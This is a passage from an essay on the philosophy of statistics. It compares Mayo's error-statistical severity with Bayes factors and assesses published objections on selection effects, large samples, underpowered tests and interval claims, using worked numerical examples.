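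Bayesians also control error at the design stage. Suppose a researcher compares two groups to find out whether a treatment has no effect or an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and treats a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence. With 36 people in each group, a real effect of that size would produce misleading evidence for no effect 9.6% of the time and an inconclusive result 55% of the time. With 190 in each group, misleading evidence becomes rare. The researcher can therefore find out before recruiting anyone that the smaller experiment is a poor test.

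### The water plant

Van Dongen and colleagues also argue that Mayo's severity ignores context. In her example, a plant discharges cooling water that is normally 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem. A hundred measurements have a mean of 152 with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. If the normal temperature were 100 degrees, the severity would still be 0.16, although a plant running 52 degrees too hot plainly needs attention. They conclude that a measure of severity should depend on what is normal.

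Mayo answers that the change does matter to the test. The sample mean is now 52 standard errors above the reference value, and she would first suspect the measuring apparatus. This result still gives no good reason to think that the mean exceeds 153, because if the mean were 153, a sample mean higher than 152 would occur 84% of the time. Counting 152 as evidence for 153 because it fits 153 much better than 100 would make it far too easy to exaggerate an effect. By the same comparison, a sample mean of 152 is overwhelming evidence for 200 degrees over 100, since it is 48 standard errors from 200 and 52 from 100.

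Mayo is right about this example. A Bayesian who estimated the temperature with a flat prior would also give a probability of 0.16 that it is above 153, and a prior centred on 100 would lower that probability further. The case for action rests on the consequences of being wrong. The claim that the mean is below 153 has a severity of 0.84, and a manager who needs to be surer than that before leaving the water alone should act now. Birnbaum's distinction between deciding that something is true and deciding to do something applies here.

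Their other complaint is that Mayo's requirement leaves out how specific a hypothesis is. She replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities measure this kind of risk. "Above 150" is imprecise, but it can still fail a test that would very probably expose it if it were false.

### One white swan

Van Dongen and colleagues think that a test always needs an explicit alternative hypothesis. They say that one swan is enough to test the claim that 90% of swans are white against the claim that all swans are black, but that testing it against the claim that fewer than 80% are white takes a large sample.

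Mayo uses the same swan example against the paper's argument. Seeing one white swan is impossible if all swans are black, so the Bayes factor for "90% are white" over "none are white" is infinite. But one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 50% or 70%. She calls this the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, which is treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis because some rival is much less likely, when the two do not cover all the possibilities. If three of the next ten swans were white, the data would still favour 90% over none by an infinite factor, but they would favour 30% over 90% by about 30,000 to 1. In Error Statistics, her earlier reply to the paper, Mayo compares the argument to concluding that a treatment works in at least 90% of patients because it worked in one.

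Severity gives a sensible result here. If the true proportion were just under 90%, a non-white swan would turn up about 10% of the time, so "at least 90% are white" passes with a severity of about 0.1. "More than 5% are white" passes with a severity of 0.95.

Mayo directs the charge only at tests that use Bayes factors, not at Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian who initially treats every percentage as equally probable raises the probability of "at least 90%" from 0.10 to 0.19 after one white swan. That is a Bayes factor of 1.9 favouring "at least 90%" over the model that allows every percentage, which is almost no evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues analysed the veterans in the same way, so they avoid the fallacy there, but they commit it in their swan example by leaving out the other percentages.

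The fallacy can also arise with the Bayes factor that the statistician Valen Johnson recommends, which compares the null hypothesis with an alternative set exactly at the cut-off for significance. With an alpha of 0.005, a result at the cut-off gives a Bayes factor of about 28, and with even prior odds the alternative has a probability of about 0.97. But the claim that the true mean is greater than the cut-off has a severity of 0.5. A reader who took the 0.97 as support for an effect at least that large would be badly misled.

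### Selection and the likelihood principle

A Bayes factor also does not depend on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. If a trial finds no benefit from a treatment, and the researcher then searches the data until they find a subgroup in which treated patients did better than controls, the Bayes factor for a benefit in that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named the subgroup in advance.

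A Bayesian could give the discovered hypothesis a low prior. Mayo replies that changing a prior because of how an experiment was run breaks the Bayesians' own rules. Lindley, himself a Bayesian, had asked why anyone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment that measures it. Mayo's objection works against a Bayesian who lowers the prior after learning about the search, but not against one who divided a small prior among all the groups at the start, as Rohde did with the trick decks. That Bayesian would remain sceptical, but the scepticism would appear only in the posterior, so a paper that reported the Bayes factor alone would omit it.

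Mayo finds a contradiction in the Bayesian version of severity proposed by Van Dongen and colleagues. They hold that we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor in its favour is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence for it would be low if its competitor were true. They also accept that the Bayes factor contains all the evidence once the data are in. If so, the probability of misleading evidence cannot be a condition for having evidence. Mayo also notes that their condition assumes the competitor is true, whereas hers assumes only that the claim is false, which covers every other possibility in the model.

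She is right that the two statements cannot both be true. A Bayesian would naturally resolve the conflict by dropping "if and only if" and treating error control as advice about study design, as Royall did.

### Error control at the design stage

On this reading the Bayesian position is consistent and has advantages. It applies the same rules to Joan, Isaac, the swans and the collisions, and doesn't require anyone to decide first whether a claim counts as a statistical hypothesis. It also avoids the choice of what to condition on, which was a problem for severity in Evans's two-by-two example, because the likelihood ratio there is the same whatever we condition on. Savage's general theory, unlike the argument from alpha and beta that he and Lindley devised, gives a reason to want this consistency in all decisions.

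Bayesians also have to state their priors, which van Dongen and colleagues count as a strength because it forces researchers to say what their theory predicts before they test it. In the collision example, a reader can see the even prior, object to it, and replace it with a narrower one. Robert's review *Error and Inference* argues that researchers' priors differ because their past experience differs, and that this does not make the priors arbitrary. It adds that scientists regard all their models as provisional, which is a reason to include rival models in the analysis from the start.

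Error control at the design stage is weakest when the researcher departs from the design. The 9.6% probability of misleading evidence applies to an experiment with one planned comparison, not to a group of patients found by searching the data. Readers of a published paper often cannot tell which they are looking at.

Mayo therefore proposes that anyone who reports a Bayes factor should also report how severely the data have tested the claim, even if only in words. She suggests that Wagenmakers, who develops software for Bayes factors, could add this to the software. A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle has no reason to treat the severity report as evidence, and the proposal does not settle what a reader should conclude when the Bayes factor is high and the severity is low. The report would still give readers information that the Bayes factor leaves out. Regulators already do something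 similar when they use simulations to estimate how often a Bayesian clinical trial would wrongly find that a treatment works.

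## Objections to severity as a measure

Mayo wants Bayesians to report severity alongside their Bayes factors, but this is worthwhile only if severity adds something to existing statistics. In the problems where she and Spanos have worked out severity most fully, standard methods give the same number.

### One number with several names

Suppose the lead test, with its standard error of 0.2, gives a sample mean of 12.4. We can ask four questions about the claim that mu is greater than 12.2.

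| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Severity of "mu is greater than 12.2" | 0.841 |
| 1 minus the p-value from testing "mu is at most 12.2" | 0.841 |
| Confidence level of the one-sided interval from 12.2 upwards | 0.841 |
| Posterior probability that mu is greater than 12.2, from a flat prior | 0.841 |

We have already seen that severity equals a p-value and a confidence level in this test. It also equals a posterior probability if we use a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every value of mu. The posterior is then a normal curve centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. Because the curve is symmetrical, the area above 12.2, which is the posterior probability that mu exceeds 12.2, equals the severity.

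In Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, reviewers of Mayo's 2018 book repeatedly questioned whether severity adds anything to existing methods. Art Owen sees no advantage over a confidence interval for someone who wants evidence that mu is at most some value m. He challenges defenders of severity to find a value that the interval includes and severity rules out, or the reverse, and to explain why severity is right. No such value exists if severity is compared with the one-sided interval at the matching level. Corey Yanofsky, a Bayesian data scientist, found Mayo's results intuitive but could not tell whether this was due to severity, because her examples all used normal models in which a default prior gives the same answers.

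Christian Hennig, another of the reviewers, holds that agreement between numbers has no value if the numbers mean different things. The posterior of 0.841 is a degree of belief that depends on a prior, the confidence level describes a method, and the severity measures how well this test has probed the claim. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, thinks severity improves on confidence intervals by giving them an inferential interpretation and assessing each claim separately. A full set of one-sided intervals already assesses each claim separately, so the improvement is mostly the interpretation. The interpretation gives a reason to care about the 0.841 in a single study, but a reader who already trusts confidence intervals would draw the same conclusions about mu.

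Severity and the flat-prior posterior probability no longer agree when the sampling plan changes, because severity must take the plan into account and the posterior does not. The choice of interpretation therefore has consequences in these cases.

### Severity in larger samples

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, the philosopher Clark Glymour argues that severity does not improve as data accumulate. A test's power to detect a given departure from H0 tends to 1 as the sample grows, because the cut-off stays fixed while the distribution of the test statistic moves away from it. Severity replaces the cut-off with the observed result, which moves with the distribution.

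Suppose mu is exactly 12.2. The severity of "mu is greater than 12.2" is the share of possible sample means that lie below the observed one. The observed mean is equally likely to fall in any tenth of its distribution, so the severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If we accept claims with a severity of at least 0.95, we will accept this false one 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Glymour concludes that severity-based inference becomes reliable in large samples only if we raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows.

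The calculation is correct, but it applies only when the true value of mu lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. For three possible true values of mu, the table gives the probability that the claim "mu is greater than 12.2" reaches a severity of 0.95.

| People measured | mu = 12.1 | mu = 12.2 | mu = 12.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1,600 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
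| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.9996 |

As the sample grows, the severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12.2 tends to 1 if mu is above 12.2 and to 0 if mu is below it. Glymour's contrast with power is misleading because the power at 12.2 concerns telling 12.2 apart from 12. The corresponding claim is that mu is greater than 12, and its severity does approach 1 if mu is 12.2. An ordinary test also has a case in which more data do not help, since it rejects an exactly true H0 with probability alpha at every sample size.

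The errors that occur 5% of the time at the boundary also become smaller as the sample grows. Suppose we always infer the lower limit for mu that has a severity of 0.95. When that limit is too high, the error averages about 0.4 standard errors, which is 0.08 for 100 people and 0.008 for 10,000. An error of 0.008 hardly matters for lead in blood.

The fixed error rate matters more when a theory predicts an exact value, such as θ = 0.2 for the collision data. If the theory is right, "θ is above 0.2" will still reach a severity of 0.95 in one experiment out of twenty, however many collisions the laboratory records. Glymour's rising threshold is sensible here and loses little power. With 10,000 people in the lead test, a threshold of 0.9999 lowers the error rate to one in 10,000 when mu is exactly 12.2, and if mu is 12.3, the claim that it is above 12.2 still passes 90% of the time. Glymour adds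 that no schedule of rising thresholds makes the method uniformly consistent. At any sample size, mu can be so close to 12.2 that we will seldom detect the difference.

Yanofsky found a worse failure in trials that may stop early. He constructed a design in which severity can fail to settle on the true value even with unlimited data. To see how this can happen, suppose researchers measure 100 people, stop if the sample mean is above 12.392, and otherwise continue until they have measured a million. They continue, and the final mean is 12.3 with a standard error of 0.002, which puts it 50 standard errors above 12.2.

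To calculate the severity of "mu is greater than 12.2", we must decide which results agree less well with the claim than the observed one. The usual convention for such trials ranks every early stop for a high mean above every result that comes later. On this ranking, the results that agree less well are those in which the trial continues and ends with a mean below 12.3. If mu were 12.2, their probability would be almost exactly the probability of continuing, 0.83. The severity is therefore 0.83, and measuring a billion people would not raise it. The flat-prior posterior probability of the claim is practically 1.

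In this example, we could avoid the problem by ranking results by how many standard errors they lie above 12.2, which makes the severity almost 1. But Yanofsky reports that his problem also arises with the other rankings he found in the literature, and Mayo and Spanos's definition does not determine which ranking to use. This objection is more serious than Glymour's because it concerns a claim that is true by a wide margin, and because Mayo insists that error probabilities must account for stopping rules.

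### Rejections from weak tests

When a test has low power, only an unusually large observed effect reaches significance, so the significant results exaggerate the true effect on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Rochefort-Maranda (2017), in *Inflated Effect Sizes and Underpowered Tests*, argues that it also distorts severity, since the severity of a claim that the effect is large rises with the observed effect.

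In his example, a computer draws ten values from each of two normal distributions with means of 1.01 and 1 and a standard deviation of 6, so the true difference in means is 0.01. The observed difference is 4.25, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.036. The claim that the true difference is greater than 0.1, ten times its actual value, has a severity of 0.961, and the claim that it is greater than 1 has a severity of 0.92.

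If mu is 12.2, the lead test rejects H0 only 17% of the time, and every rejection gives the false claim "mu is greater than 12.2" a severity of at least 0.83. The average sample mean among rejections is about 12.5, so the observed excess over 12 is on average two and a half times the true excess. Whenever such a test rejects H0, the claim that mu is greater than its true value has a severity of at least 1 minus the power. With 1,050 people, the power at 12.2 is 0.9 and this minimum falls to 0.1, so the inflation comes from low power.

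*Severity and Trustworthy Evidence* (Spanos, 2022) replies that Rochefort-Maranda's sample was a "bad draw". Its ten differences tend to fall from first to last, which violates the assumption that they all come from one distribution. Adding an eleventh observation raises the p-value to 0.067, and the p-value stays above 0.05 up to the eighteenth. Five other seeds for the random-number generator give no rejection. Spanos also thinks that at least 40 observations are necessary to check the assumptions properly.

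The last point is sound, but the rest of the reply is weak. The computer drew the data from exactly the model that the test assumes, so any trend is due to chance. Spanos calls the trend significant at the 0.05 level, but it is only 1.81 standard errors from 0, and with ten observations even a one-sided test requires 1.86. With other seeds the test rarely rejects, as it should when the true difference is almost 0, but a scientist with one real sample cannot try another seed.

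Mayo (2022) gives a better answer in *A statistically significant result indicates H’ (μ > μ’) when POW(μ’) is low*. In her example the standard error is 1 and the sample mean is 152, so the claim that mu is greater than 150.04 has a severity of about 0.975. If mu turns out to be 150.01, the claim is false, but a method with a 2.5% error rate will sometimes be wrong. We don't reject confidence intervals just because we can imagine a true value outside one. Rochefort-Maranda's simulations support her. He repeated his experiment 100,000 times, and the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as far as a test could detect, so only about one repetition in twenty gave a significant result.

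Mayo accepts that the observed effect exaggerates the true one in such cases, but she denies that it is the right estimate. Error Statistics' *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) recommends the lower bound of a confidence interval instead. The claim that the true difference exceeds the observed 4.25 has a severity of only 0.5, which is already a reason not to rely on the observed effect. But the lower 95% bound in Rochefort-Maranda's example is 0.4, still forty times the true difference.

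The disagreement is about which results to count. Suppose mu is 12.2. If researchers report severities whatever the outcome of the test, the claim "mu is greater than 12.2" will reach a severity of 0.95 in 5% of studies. If journals publish only rejections, it will reach 0.95 in about 30% of the published studies. A commenter on Mayo's post suggested calculating severity among significant results alone, as the table does for the lead test.

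| Sample mean | SEV(mu > 12.2), all results | SEV(mu > 12.2), significant results only |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 12.6 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 12.8 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

For Rochefort-Maranda's data, even the claim that the difference is greater than 0 falls to 1 − 0.036/0.05, or 0.28.

Mayo's principles seem to require this correction for anyone who would not have reported a nonsignificant result, because reporting only significant results is a biasing selection effect. Rochefort-Maranda is therefore right that we should not take severities calculated from published rejections at face value, especially in fields where small studies are common. But he is wrong to conclude that severity is an inadequate measure, because his calculation ignores this selection, and severity misleads only at the expected rate when all results are reported.

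### Intervals, several parameters and complex models

Robert objected in his review of Mayo's book that its models have one or at most two parameters and are nearly always normal. He has no idea how severity would work in complex models with many nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the data but are not of interest themselves. Hennig similarly expects the severity of tests that check a model's assumptions to be hard to calculate in most cases.

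We can calculate the severity of a one-sided claim wherever we have a p-value for its denial. This includes tests with a nuisance parameter, such as Rochefort-Maranda's, where Student's t-distribution accounts for the unknown standard deviation, and data that are not normally distributed, such as Spanos's collision data. But in many complex models no single test is best, and different tests give different p-values and therefore different severities.

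Two-sided claims are a problem for severity even in the lead test. Suppose the sample mean is 12.4 and someone claims that mu lies between 12.39 and 12.41. If we measure agreement by the distance of the sample mean from this interval, nearly every other result would agree less well. Even if mu were 12.39, the probability of a worse fit would be 0.96, so the claim has a severity of 0.96. Yet it implies that mu is greater than 12.39, which has a severity of only 0.52, and a claim should not pass more severely than another claim it implies.

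We could instead take the lower of the severities of the two halves, which gives the sensible answer of 0.52. But then the claim that mu is within 0.4 of the sample mean always has a severity of 0.977, although such claims are true only 95.4% of the time. The guarantee that lets a researcher choose a claim after seeing the data holds for one-sided claims but not for two-sided ones.

In *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin find the same gap in Mayo's ordinary procedure. Mayo assesses lower limits for mu after a rejection and upper limits otherwise. Suppose mu is 12.2 and a researcher always makes the strongest claim with a severity of 0.95. In 5% of studies the test rejects and the lower limit is false, and in another 5% it fails to reject and the upper limit is false, so the researcher is wrong in 10%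 of studies. Cella and Martin ask why error statisticians would control the errors of the first test but not those of the whole inquiry.

They also object that severity turns the p-value into a measure of support for H0. If the test does not reject H0, the severity of "mu is at most 12" equals the p-value, for instance 0.31 when the sample mean is 12.1. In the lead test, the severities of "greater than m" and "at most m" also always add up to 1. This is awkward for Mayo and Spanos, who used George's stuck scale to show that a test can be poor for both a claim and its denial.

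Their alternative gives each value of mu a plausibility, the probability of a result that fits that value no better than the observed one does, if the value were true. In the lead test this is the two-sided p-value. The plausibility of a claim is the highest plausibility of any value it allows, and the support for a claim is 1 minus the plausibility of its denial. For one-sided claims in the lead test, support equals 2 × SEV − 1 if the severity is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

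| Claim, with a sample mean of 12.4 | Severity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| mu is greater than 12 | 0.977 | 0.954 |
| mu is greater than 12.2 | 0.841 | 0.683 |
| mu is greater than 12.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| mu is at most 12.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| mu is between 12 and 12.8 | 0.977 (lower of the two halves) | 0.954 |

With support, unlike severity, the probability that any false claim at all receives a value of 0.95 or more is at most 5%, whichever claims the researcher examines and whenever they choose them. The denial of a false claim includes the true value of mu, so the support for any false claim is at most 1 minus the plausibility of the true value. That plausibility is 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of studies. The argument holds for any number of parameters, and one analysis of a clinical trial can provide support for claims about the difference between two risks or about their ratio.

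Cella and Martin acknowledge that deriving support from a joint analysis reduces sensitivity. Suppose a study measures several unrelated normal means, and one of them is 1.96 standard errors above 0. If that mean is analysed alone, the claim that it is not 0 has a support of 0.95. In a joint analysis of all the means, the support falls to 0.85 with two means, 0.43 with five and 0.05 with ten. A researcher who cares about only one mean can use a more sensitive analysis designed for it, but must choose that mean before seeing the data.
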